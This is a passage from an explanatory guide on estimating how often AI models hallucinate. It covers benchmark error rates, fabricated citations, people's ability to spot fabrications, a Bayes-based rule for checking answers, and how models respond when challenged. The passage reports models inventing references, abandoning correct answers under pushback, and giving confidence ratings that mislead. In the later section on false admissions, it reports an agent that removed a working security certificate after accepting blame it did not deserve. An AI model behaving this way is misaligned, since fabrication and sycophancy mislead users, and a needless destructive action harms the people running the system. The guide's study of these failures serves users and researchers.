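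Models rarely make mistakes about widely repeated facts, such as the boiling point of ethanol, and many chatbots can search the web, which the test doesn't allow. So the converted figure is best treated as a rough upper limit for ordinary factual questions. It may be about right for a lawyer who asks about an obscure procedural rule with search turned off.

Long answers need a further adjustment, because each test question covers a single fact. If an answer contains 30 separate claims and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 45%. So a user can reasonably expect an error somewhere in a long answer and still believe any particular sentence in it. A user who finds one mistake and dismisses the whole answer as invented will reject many true claims.

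Published figures also go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that in November 2025 only four of the 40 models tested had a net score above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67 on the revised, harder set of questions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that later that month OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days, and the hallucination rate fell from 60% to 54%.

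The rate doesn't always fall. GPT-6 Astra scored 50% on the revised test in October, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra scored 59% in November. The rate can also vary with the effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. A user who looks up a figure should therefore match the exact model and, where the product shows it, the effort setting. A remembered headline that "AI hallucinates half the time" is of little use, since it probably refers to a different model and "half" may not mean half of all answers.

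### The same model, a different task: references

The references that AI systems give show how much the error rate depends on the task. They are also easier to study than most kinds of answer, because researchers can check thousands of them against databases.

AI models often invent references when they write them from memory. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models without web search for scholarly references in four fields, including climate science and biomedical research. The models produced nearly 70,000, which Naser looked up in three scholarly databases. The share with no good match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures probably overstate how many references were invented, since a second check of 75 counted as invented found that 8 were real. Several of the ten models were small and cheap, so the figures may not apply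 to the strongest ones.

Newer models did not always fabricate less. The fabrication rate for OpenAI's small model fell from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini, while the rate for Anthropic's rose from 48.8% with Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% with Haiku 4.5. For all ten models, the rate was 12 to 24 percentage points higher when Naser asked for "recent and influential" works than for "seminal and foundational" ones, probably because classic papers appear far more often in the training text than recent ones.

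The error rate can depend as much on the subject as on the model. Naser cites a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depressive disorder, but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. A psychiatrist who had tested the model only on depression would have trusted its references on the less familiar conditions far too much.

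Web search lowers the rate, but not to zero. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested web addresses that ten systems with search had cited as sources. It counted an address as invented if it failed to load and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had never saved a copy. If there was an archived copy, the address counted as a real page that had since disappeared. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses were invented, depending on the system.

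A dead link is stronger evidence of fabrication from some AI systems than from others. For OpenAI's deep research agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report, 10.1% of links failed but only 3.5% were invented. About two thirds of its dead links had once led to real pages. For four other OpenAI models in the study, every dead link was invented.

Rao and colleagues found that deep research agents invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for ordinary models with search. But there were only two such agents, and Google's invented 13.3% while OpenAI's invented 3.5%, which is lower than most of the ordinary models. Knowing that a system is a deep research agent is therefore not much help without knowing which one. Google's agent also cited more addresses, about 113 per report compared with about 41 for OpenAI's, so a typical Google report contained about 15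 invented addresses and a typical OpenAI report one or two.

In a second set of questions, covering 32 fields, Rao and colleagues counted all the links that failed, whether invented or dead. Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed 4.0% of the time in mathematics and 17.4% of the time in healthcare and medicine. All of these models are now at least a year old. The problem can be partly fixed, since the share of failed links in the final answers dropped below 1% when the researchers gave three models a tool for testing their own links.

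Academic search tools can do better still because of how they are built. Aaron Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, describes a typical design. The tool searches an index of real papers and labels each result. A language model then writes an answer using those labels, and ordinary code checks that every label in the answer matches a retrieved paper. If one doesn't, the model rewrites the answer. The code, not the model, then fills in the authors, title and link. This leaves almost no way for the model to invent a paper, though it can still misreport what a real one found.

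Tay checked 100 references, 50 each from the tools Consensus and Undermind, and found that none were invented. An automated checker had flagged seven as suspicious, but all seven were real works with errors in their catalog details. The test was small and informal, but its result agrees with two 2024 studies that Tay cites.

A reader may also find an AI-generated reference in a published paper, after authors and reviewers have had a chance to remove it. In *Phantom References* (2026), Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem searched papers from four leading computer science conferences for references that cited nonexistent works or had substantially wrong author lists. Such references usually made up less than 1% of the total, but about 5% of the 2025 papers at two of the conferences contained at least two of them.

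| Where the reference comes from | What the researchers counted as invented | Share invented |
|---|---|---|
| Models without search (Naser) | Works with no good match in three databases | 11% to 57% |
| Models with web search (Rao and colleagues) | Failed web addresses with no archived copy | 3% to 9% |
| Two deep research agents (Rao and colleagues) | Failed web addresses with no archived copy | 3.5% and 13% |
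| Two academic search tools (Tay) | Works that don't exist | 0 of 100 |
| Peer-reviewed conference papers (Russinovich and colleagues) | Works that don't exist or have the wrong authors | Usually under 1% |

The rows don't measure exactly the same thing, since a model can cite a real paper with an invented address, but the differences are large enough to be useful. About half the references that some small models give from memory are fabricated, while almost all of those from an academic search tool are real. So the first thing to find out about a reference is whether the system looked it up. These rates only cover whether the source exists. A real source may not support the claim it is attached to, and the share of references that fail in that way could be much higher.

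### Measuring the rate yourself

No published test covers a particular person's questions about, say, local building rules or the history of one football club. Someone who often asks the same kind of question can keep a log of checked answers and count the errors.

A quick way to begin is to ask about things the user already knows. Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, compared 29 models by asking them about his own life, so he could spot mistakes without an outside source. This works well for comparing systems, but it is a poor guide to the error rate on other subjects, because the text that models learn from contains little about most people's lives. An accountant would learn more by asking about tax rules they know by heart.

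A log of real questions is better, provided the answers to check are chosen without regard to how they look. People tend to check answers that seem odd, and a log of those will make the system look worse than it is. Checking every fifth answer, or all the answers from one randomly chosen day a week, avoids this. Each entry should include the date, the model, whether it searched the web, the kind of question and the verdict. If the model declined to answer, the log should record that but not count it as an answer.

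Some answers will be too hard to check, and these belong in a separate category. If 5 of 50 answers are wrong and another 5 remain unsettled, the error rate is between 10% and 20%, before allowing for sampling error.

In a short log, the measured error rate can differ a lot from the true rate by chance. If a share *p* of *n* checked answers is wrong, the margin of error is roughly 2 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the true rate will lie within that distance of *p* about 95% of the time. With 5 wrong answers out of 50, *p* is 10% and the margin is about 8 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 2% and 18%. The formula is unreliable with only a few errors. A simple correction is to add two wrong answers and two right ones to the log before calculating, which here gives a range of about 4% to 22%.

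That range is wide, but it rules out both the belief that the system invents half of what it says and the belief that it is practically never wrong. Halving the margin requires four times as many checked answers. Larger samples also narrow the range in professional studies. Rao and colleagues had 336 addresses from GPT-4.1 and estimated its rate of invention at 5.4%, with a range of 3.0% to 7.7%. For Google's deep research agent, they had more than 11,000, and the range was only 12.7% to 13.9%.

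Even if a log contains no errors, the system's error rate may be above zero. The usual rule of thumb is that the highest plausible rate is 3 divided by the number of checked answers, so 30 correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to 10%. By the same rule, Tay's 100 genuine references are compatible with a fabrication rate of up to about 3%, or 6% for either tool alone.

These formulas assume that errors occur independently, but errors in the same conversation are often related. If a model misunderstands a question at the start and then gives eight wrong answers that depend on the misunderstanding, those answers are closer to one error than to eight. Taking one answer from each conversation solves the problem.

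Dividing the log into narrower kinds of question gives error rates that are more relevant to the next question of each kind, but each rate rests on fewer answers. A rate for recent medical references, for example, may rest on only six. A sensible compromise is to start with two or three broad groups, such as well-known facts, obscure facts and references, and divide a group further only when results clearly differ within it.

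A log also goes out of date when the model changes. Few people could have checked 50 answers from GPT-6 Sol in the seven days before OpenAI replaced it. The old entries still give a reasonable first guess about the new model, especially about which kinds of question it is likely to get wrong, but its errors have to be counted separately. If 20 answers checked after an update were all correct, an error rate of up to 15% would still be plausible.

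## Weighing a suspicion and deciding whether to check

Before anyone reads an answer, the system's error rate gives the chance that it is wrong. If the answer then looks invented to the user, how far this should raise the estimate depends on how much more often false answers look invented than true ones do. The impression is useful evidence if false answers look invented three times as often, but if both look invented equally often, even a strong impression is no evidence that the answer is false.

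### How well people spot fabrications

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each of 54 general questions: one genuine, one with a minor hallucination and one with a major hallucination. For example, the genuine answer about the sun's color when viewed from space was white, the minor hallucination was a pale violet, and the major one was a neon green that space agencies had kept secret. The 419 participants recognised 72% of the genuine answers and 53% of the major hallucinations, but only 29% of the minor ones.

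Participants' suspicions were therefore of very little help in telling minor hallucinations from genuine answers. If participants disbelieved every genuine answer they failed to recognise, they suspected 28% of the genuine answers and 29% of the minor hallucinations. The real difference was probably somewhat larger, because they rated accuracy on a five-point scale and may have given some genuine answers a middling score.

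Newer models seem to make it harder to tell genuine answers from hallucinations. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) repeated the design with GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. Participants who saw no search results believed the hallucinations more than the comparable group in the earlier experiment had. On average, they rated minor hallucinations 3.66 out of 5, up from 3.29, and major ones 3.01, up from 2.56. Both groups rated genuine answers 3.98. The researchers had also changed their instructions for producing the hallucinations, so the newer models may not explain the whole increase. In the 2026 experiment by Nahar and colleagues, which used newer models again, participants whose system always answered rated genuine answers 3.98 and hallucinations 3.06, still just above the middle of the scale.

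In the same experiment, people did not trust a system's answers more when it sometimes declined to give one. They were right not to, since half the answers were false in every group. With real models, people who respond this way can miss a reason to trust the answers more, because a model that declines when it lacks the answer gives fewer wrong ones.

People judge an answer better when they have something to compare it with. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 participants a picture, a short description of a situation and a model's reasoning about whether the conduct in it was acceptable. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained an error. They reported one in 66% of the cases with invented details and in 15.5% of the sound ones. When the researchers had instead left out a necessary step, only 39% noticed. Participants could check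 invented details against the picture, but someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject usually has only the answer.

### Which signs to go by

The signs people say they use to spot hallucinations vary in reliability. When Nahar and colleagues asked participants in 2024 why they had judged answers to be hallucinations, 71% mentioned unverifiable claims, 58% logical errors and 58% a lack of common sense. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 58% of the users who had encountered hallucinations named poor content quality as the main sign. People who rely on poor quality will miss fabrications that are well written. Treating unverifiable claims as false again confuses an unconfirmed answer with a wrong one.

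The length of an AI's explanation is a misleading sign of its accuracy. In experiments described by UC Irvine (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people a language model's answers to exam-style questions and asked how likely each was to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy and were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even when those answers were no more accurate.

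Confident wording is not much better as a sign that an answer is right. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted three models from 2024 to say how sure they were of their answers to multiple-choice questions in five languages. About 15% of GPT-4o's most strongly worded answers were wrong, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The other two models, both versions of Llama, were wrong in 39% and 49% of their most strongly worded answers. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded certain, but the Llama models were about equally accurate however they phrased their answers.

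A confident tone can also make readers less careful. In Park and colleagues' experiment, participants' odds of reporting an error were about two fifths lower with a confident tone than with a neutral one. Expressions of doubt are more useful when developers tie them to the model's internal confidence, as Steyvers and colleagues did in a second experiment. But a user can't assume a given chatbot works this way.

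Contradictions within an answer are much better evidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult two-option questions along with a model's answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. In one, the model claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, a share of about half.

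Yet participants agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Most participants either missed the contradiction or did not think it mattered. Reading an answer once for sums that don't add up takes less than a minute and needs no outside source. But a contradiction does not show which of the two statements is false, and the mistake may be in a minor detail.

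In the same experiment, surprise was the worst guide to whether an answer was wrong. Kim and colleagues took their questions from two children's books of weird but true facts and kept those that fewer than half of a pilot group answered correctly. When the model gave an answer without an explanation or links, participants agreed with 67% of its right answers and 78% of its wrong ones. They were more likely to reject a true answer than a false one, so a rejection was weak evidence that the answer was true. Kim and colleagues attribute this to their choice of questions, and it would be a mistake to expect the same result on ordinary ones. But people often ask chatbots questions on which their own expectations are unreliable.

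Surprise is useful to the extent that the reader would have known the fact if it were true. Suppose a cardiologist knows 95% of the standard heart drugs. Only 5% of the real names will be unfamiliar, compared with practically all the invented ones, so an invented name is about 20 times as likely to be unfamiliar as a real one. But if the cardiologist has heard of only one in ten products launched this week, 90% of the real names will be unfamiliar too, and the ratio falls to about 1.1 to 1. Workloft made its mistake with a release that was two days old. For events later than the reader's knowledge, "I have never heard of this" should barely change the estimate of whether a claim is true.

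### Combining a suspicion with the error rate

By Bayes' rule, reading an answer should multiply your odds that it is false by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often false answers look like this one than true answers do.

Suppose 60% of a system's false answers and 20% of its true ones look invented to a reader. The likelihood ratio is 3. If the base rate is 5%, then 50 of every 1,000 answers are false, and 30 of those look invented. Of the 950 true answers, 190 also look invented. The reader therefore suspects 220 answers, of which only 30, or 13.6%, are false.

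If 40% of answers are false, the same reader suspects 240 of the 400 false answers and 120 of the 600 true ones, so 66.7% of the suspected answers are now false. The reader is no better at spotting inventions than before, and the answers look no stranger.

The rule also applies to answers that look fine, which have a 2.6% chance of being false at the lower base rate and 25% at the higher one. A sound-looking answer from the poor system is therefore more doubtful than a strange one from the good system. People who judge only by how an answer reads will rank these two the wrong way round.

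The 60% and 20% figures are invented, but the experiments suggest that they are plausible for fairly obvious falsehoods and too generous for subtle ones. The table applies the measured rates to both base rates.

| Experiment and type of falsehood | True answers suspected | False answers suspected | Likelihood ratio | Chance a suspected answer is false (base rate 5%) | Chance a suspected answer is false (base rate 40%) |
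|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising facts, bare answers (Kim and colleagues) | 33% | 22% | 0.7 | 3% | 31% |
| Minor hallucinations (Nahar and colleagues, 2024) | up to 28% | 29% | about 1 | 5% | 41% |
| Major hallucinations (Nahar and colleagues, 2024) | up to 28% | 53% | about 1.9 | 9% | 56% |
| Invented details, picture at hand (Park and colleagues) | 15.5% | 66% | 4.3 | 18% | 74% |

For Kim and colleagues, "suspected" means that the participant gave a different answer from the model's, which people can do without suspecting that the model made its answer up. Even with the best ratio in the table, most suspicions about a system that is wrong 5% of the time are mistaken.

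A reader can easily count the same evidence twice. When a claim is surprising, recent and missing from everything the reader knows, these three reasons for doubt largely come from one fact, that the reader hasn't heard of it. Multiplying three ratios together would make the answer look far more doubtful than it is. Likewise, if the base rate comes from a log of obscure questions, it already accounts for obscurity, which should not count again as a reason for suspicion.

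### Accept, check or discard

Deciding what to do with a suspect answer takes more than a probability, because the two possible mistakes rarely do equal harm. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is false, *a* the loss from acting on a false answer, *b* the loss from discarding a true one and *c* the loss from running a reliable check, such as the time it takes. The average loss from accepting the answer is *pa*, since the loss occurs only if the answer is false. The average loss from discarding it is (1 − *p*)*b*. The loss from checking is *c* whether or not the answer is true. The best choice is the one with the smallest average loss.

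If no check is available, accepting is better than discarding when *pa* is less than (1 − *p*)*b*, or equivalently when *p* is below *b*/(*a* + *b*). Suppose a report writer gets a figure from a chatbot. Using a false figure would mean 200 minutes of corrections later (*a*), and dropping a true one would mean 50 minutes of work to replace it (*b*). The threshold is 50/250, so the writer should accept the figure if its chance of being false is below 20%.

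Checking beats accepting if *p* is above *c*/*a*, and it beats discarding if *p* is below 1 − *c*/*b*. A 10-minute check is worth doing for any *p* between 5% and 80%, and a 30-minute check for any *p* between 15% and 40%. A check that takes more than 40 minutes is never worth doing, because accepting and discarding each lose 40 minutes on average at the 20% threshold, and at any other *p* one of them loses less.

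Here are the four cases from the Bayes example, with costs in minutes.

| Base rate and look of the answer | Chance it is false | Cost of accepting | Cost of discarding | Best choice if a check takes 10 minutes | Best choice if a check takes 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, looks fine | 2.6% | 5 | 49 | Accept | Accept |
| 5%, looks invented | 13.6% | 27 | 43 | Check | Accept |
| 40%, looks fine | 25% | 50 | 37.5 | Check | Check |
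| 40%, looks invented | 66.7% | 133 | 17 | Check | Discard |

The right response to a suspicious figure depends on which system produced it and how long a check takes. If a check takes 10 minutes, the writer should check a suspicious figure from either system. If it takes 30 minutes, the writer should use the suspicious figure from the good system and drop the one from the poor system, without checking either. The only figure worth a 30-minute check is one from the poor system that looks fine.

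A writer who can't check a figure that has a 25% chance of being false should leave it out. But if the writer tells colleagues that the chatbot invented such figures, the accusation will be false three times out of four.

We can only guess roughly at the losses, but that is often enough. For a lawyer, filing an invented citation might be 200 times as bad as leaving out a real one. The lawyer should then accept a citation unchecked only if the chance that it is invented is below about 0.5%, and hardly any system is reliably that accurate. In a pub quiz, a wrong answer and a missed right one are equally bad, so the threshold is 50% and the player should accept any answer that is more likely to be right than wrong.

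The rule is also a reason to be less critical of people who don't check. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source link, although each had four questions with links. They received a flat payment, so a wrong answer didn't reduce their pay, and with so little at stake even a click may have been too much trouble. Not checking would be much harder to defend in someone looking up the dose of a medicine.

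The error rate doesn't have to be exact either. In the earlier example of a log with 5 wrong answers out of 50, the plausible range for the true error rate was about 4% to 22%. With a likelihood ratio of 3, a suspicious answer would have an 11% to 46% chance of being false. If a check takes 10 minutes, the writer should check at any probability in that range. If it takes 30, any of the three choices could be right. Measuring the error rate precisely is worthwhile mainly when checks take a long time.

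### When the check can be wrong

Few checks are as reliable as the perfect one assumed so far. A search can turn up a page that repeats the error, and a colleague can misremember. If a check passes a share *m* of false answers and rejects a share *f* of true ones, the average loss for a user who follows its result is *c* + *pma* + (1 − *p*)*fb*. The two terms added to *c* account for the false answers accepted and the true answers rejected.

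If the check passes one in ten false figures and rejects one in ten true ones, a 10-minute check of the suspicious figure from the good system loses about 17 minutes in all, which is still less than the 27 lost by accepting it. For the suspicious figure from the poor system, checking loses 25 minutes and discarding only 17, so the best choice changes from checking to discarding. A 10-minute check is now worth doing when *p* is between about 8% and 54%, instead of between 5% and 80%. A 30-minute check is worth doing only between about 19% and 23%, so the writer can almost always rule it out.

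A check also depends on how well the person reads the result. In the 2025 experiment by Nahar and colleagues, about 91% of the search results contained at least one correct answer. Participants who ran their own searches rated genuine answers higher than those who saw no results (4.16 versus 3.98) and major hallucinations lower (2.63 versus 3.01). But they rated minor hallucinations at 3.42, only about a quarter of a point lower than those who saw no results. Many searchers apparently didn't notice that the correct answer in their results conflicted with what the model had written. A user who assumes that a quick search is 90% reliable for subtle errors is probably being optimistic.

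### A check so cheap that trust hardly matters

At the other extreme, anyone with the right skills can test some claims in minutes and with near certainty. One such claim, about a famous algebra problem called the Jacobian conjecture, appeared in July 2026. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length by adding and multiplying. Such a map can be undone close to a given point if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant isn't zero there. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the whole map.

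On 20 July Levent Alpöge announced a map in three variables that breaks the rule, crediting the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to it. A reader who had learned that the problem was open had every ordinary reason for suspicion. The news was surprising, it was recent and it involved a kind of system known for inventing things. But the claim came with the map itself:

*F*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = ( (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*), *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*), 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z* )

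Checking the counterexample takes two steps. First, one works out the determinant, which is −2 everywhere. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) calls this a "tedious but simple calculus exercise", and algebra software can do it. Then one puts in the points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) and checks that both give (−1/4, 0, 0). In the last coordinate, for example, the first point gives 0 because *x* is 0, and the second gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5, which is also 0. Since two different inputs have the same output, the map has no inverse, and the conjecture is false in three dimensions. It is also false in every higher dimension, because one can leave the extra variables unchanged.

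In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calls the verification of the map "extremely quick" but thinks brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients have to vanish, while a general polynomial of this degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

If the check takes one minute and the other figures stay as they were, it is worth doing for any *p* between 0.5% and 98%. A mathematician who thinks AI systems get nine in ten such claims wrong and one who thinks they get one in ten wrong should therefore both run the check, and a minute later they will agree about the claim. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) went further than a hand calculation and verified the example in Isabelle/HOL,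 a program that checks every step of a proof mechanically. Their entry carries the date of the announcement, and they note that checks in Lean, a similar program, appeared the same day.

The easy check shows that the map is a counterexample, but not how much of the work Fable did. For that, a reader still has to rely on Alpöge's account. Many AI answers also combine claims that are easy to check with claims that aren't. A user can test the easy ones right away and then decide how much to trust the rest.

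## Questioning the model: what a retraction or a repeated answer shows

The quickest way to check a doubtful answer is to ask the model about it. In a poll by TELUS Digital (2026), 60% of respondents had asked an AI assistant a follow-up question like "Are you sure?" Only 14% said the answer had changed, and a quarter of that group thought the new answer was more accurate. According to CXM's *Questioning AI Rarely Improves Its Answers, Study Finds*, another 40% of that group thought it was about the same, and 26% couldn't tell which was right.

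When a user asks "Did you make that up?" and the model apologizes and retracts its answer, the retraction is evidence of an error only if the model retracts wrong answers more often than right ones. Many models retract both, so a retraction alone does not settle whether the answer was wrong.

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, attribute this largely to how human raters influence training. If raters prefer a humble reply to an insistent one, even when the insistent one is right, the model learns to change its answer when a user doubts it. Researchers call this tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy *sycophancy*. Research on models that give up correct answers goes back to 2023 experiments by an Anthropic team and by the creators of a test called FlipFlop.

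### Right answers abandoned and wrong answers corrected

Saadat and Nemzer gave four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. They replied to each answer with "Are you sure?" and, in a separate run from the same answer, with "You are wrong!" Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked an older open model 200 trivia questions and challenged its answers with "I think that's wrong". Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked each of two very small models nearly 200 trivia questions. The four challenges in this study included plain doubt ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?") and an emotional appeal ("That answer really upsets me").

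| Model | Challenge | Right answers changed to wrong | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Saadat and Nemzer) | "Are you sure?" | 2 of 169 (1%) | 7 of 31 (23%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | "You are wrong!" | 14 of 169 (8%) | 11 of 31 (35%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "Are you sure?" | 9 of 131 (7%) | 10 of 69 (14%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "You are wrong!" | 93 of 131 (71%) | 11 of 69 (16%) |
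| GPT-5.2 | "Are you sure?" | 72 of 133 (54%) | 6 of 67 (9%) |
| GPT-5.2 | "You are wrong!" | 30 of 133 (23%) | 11 of 67 (16%) |
| Llama 4 Scout | "Are you sure?" | 6 of 73 (8%) | 12 of 127 (9%) |
| Llama 4 Scout | "You are wrong!" | 14 of 73 (19%) | 18 of 127 (14%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Tran) | "I think that's wrong" | 71 of 119 (60%) | 12 of 81 (15%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (Aamir and Bin Adil) | Four wordings | 42% | 13% |
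| Llama-3.2-1B (Aamir and Bin Adil) | Four wordings | 43% | 14% |

The results depend heavily on the model and the wording. GPT-5.2 changed far more right answers after mild doubt than after flat contradiction, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the reverse. Similarly, Aamir and Bin Adil found that plain doubt overturned more of the Qwen model's right answers than the emotional appeal did (50% versus 38%), but fewer of the Llama model's (38% versus 52%). Experience with one chatbot is therefore a poor guide to what another's retractions mean.

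The last column counts only cases in which the model then gave the right answer. A model can also replace one wrong answer with another, or withdraw an answer without giving a new one. These rates therefore don't show how often models retract wrong answers, which a user needs to know to interpret a retraction.

### How much a retraction should count

Suppose a model retracts 90% of its wrong answers and 50% of its right ones when challenged, and 10% of its answers are wrong. Of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong, and the model retracts 90 of them. It also retracts 450 of the 900 right ones. So 450 of the 540 retracted answers, or about 83%, were right. A retraction therefore raises the chance that an answer is wrong only from 10% to about 17%.

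In this example, the model's answer to a challenge is more informative when it stands by what it said. It does so for 10 wrong answers and 450 right ones, so the chance of an error falls to about 2%. This result depends on the invented figure of 90%, however. If a model stands by most of its errors, a repeated answer is little evidence that the answer is right.

In an experiment that produced similar figures, Tran told Qwen2.5-7B to reply "ABSTAIN" if it was not confident. It did so for 94% of the questions it had twice answered wrongly and 62% of those it had twice answered correctly. If 10% of its answers were wrong, about 86% of the answers withdrawn at those rates would be right.

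A retraction is better evidence of an error when the model has reworked the problem. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested how models responded to challenges on arithmetic problems that required tracing a small program through many rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed numerical work in 15% of its replies when it wasn't challenged. Under four of the six polite challenges, it did so in 70% to 91% of replies, and at least 85% of those replies ended with the right answer. It gave up wrong answers much more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually switched answers without showing any work. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Haiku gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 percentage points, so a retraction was slight evidence that its original answer had been right.

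A user can therefore look for a specific reason in the retraction, such as a corrected sum, and check it. A retraction like "You're right, I apologize for the confusion" contains no reason to check.

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found almost no retractions under pushback in a small test of recent models, with a rate of at most 3.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But Haiku readily switched answers in Huang and Zhang's arithmetic test, so the small test was probably too easy to provoke retractions. *Narration-of-Thought* interprets its results the same way.

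*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured false admissions in newer models working as agents. Across 365 tasks, the researchers blamed an agent that had done its work correctly for a problem it had not caused, and withheld the facts that would have settled whether it was at fault. The share of runs in which the agent at least partly accepted the blame ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 68.7% for Qwen-3.5-9B, with 8.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 41.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that a website had no replacement security certificate, but still removed the working one and cut off the site's secure connections.

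These rates limit how much an admission proves. Suppose 10% of a model's work is wrong and the model admits every real error. At Qwen's rate of false admissions, only 14% of admissions would be correct, compared with 76% at Claude Sonnet 5's rate. Mao and colleagues also tested a rule that required new, checkable evidence before an agent undid verified work. In two models, the rule cut false admissions from 39% of runs to 17%.

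### Asking without accusing

Leading questions are a particularly bad test. When Tran stated a wrong answer, without saying the model had made a mistake, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 77 of its 119 right answers. When Tran stated the right answer instead, the model corrected 57 of its 81 wrong ones. A user who asks "Wasn't it 1987?" may well get agreement whether or not that year is correct.

A question such as "Where does this figure come from?" doesn't suggest an answer and may produce a source to look up outside the chat. But the model can invent the source too. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that most responses contained a reference to a paper that matched nothing in the index it was checked against. A model can also attach an invented reference to a true claim, so a fake source is a reason to discard the reference but doesn't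 prove the claim false.

Asking a model how confident it is may help little, or even mislead. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that four families of open models reported more confidence in fabrications than in correct answers. Saadat and Nemzer asked their models to rate their confidence from 1 to 100, then added the rating to the score for a right answer and subtracted it for a wrong one. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest total, 13,795, which they treat as a sign of good calibration. But Gemini gave 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones, so it would have scored 13,800 by always rating its confidence at 100. Its total therefore doesn't show that it was less confident when it was wrong. GPT-5.2 scored 8,543 and would have scored only 6,600 by always saying 100, so its ratings did help separate right answers from wrong ones.

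Telling a model to put accuracy first can make it less sycophantic. In *FIGS* (2026), such an instruction cut GPT-6 Astra's rate of sycophantic failures from 27.4% to 3.1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 7.4%. With the instruction, the models also failed more often by being too cold towards the user. The test covered sycophancy in general, so it doesn't show how much stronger the instruction would make a retraction as evidence that an answer was wrong.

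A new conversation removes the accusation and any pressure to defend the earlier answer, but the model may still answer wrongly. Tran took the 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly and asked it each one again in a new chat, and it got none right. This was partly because the model always chose the most likely next word, so its answers had little chance to vary. Ordinary chatbots usually choose with some randomness, so asking them more than once is useful.

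### Asking several times

When the training text repeats a fact often, the model usually gives the same answer each time it is asked. A model that has to guess may give different answers, because many can be plausible. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. If a model picked at random from 365 dates, three guesses would all match only about once in 133,000 times. Three random guesses at a yes-or-no question match a quarter of the time, so agreement there is much weaker evidence that the model isn't guessing.

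References show a similar pattern. Naser found that only 28.6% of the references a model produced in just one of three runs matched a real work. References that several models produced independently were more likely to be real. A long passage that a model repeats almost word for word is even stronger evidence, which is why Weiss's repeated extractions of the soul document pointed to a real text.

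A model that repeatedly gives the same answer may still be wrong, because it can repeat a misconception that is common in its training text as steadily as a fact. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a mistake "self-consistent" if the model gives the same wrong answer in 15 random samples as well as in its default response. Further sampling from that model is unlikely to expose such an error.

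How much it helps to repeat a question depends on how often the model repeats its wrong answers. Suppose a user asks each question five times, 10% of the model's first answers are wrong, and the model gives the same answer all five times for 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 first answers, 810 right ones and 30 wrong ones are consistent, so a consistent answer has a 3.6% chance of being wrong. Of the other 160, 70 (44%) are wrong. But if the model repeats 80% of its wrong answers, a consistent answer has a 9% chance of being wrong, barely below the original 10%.

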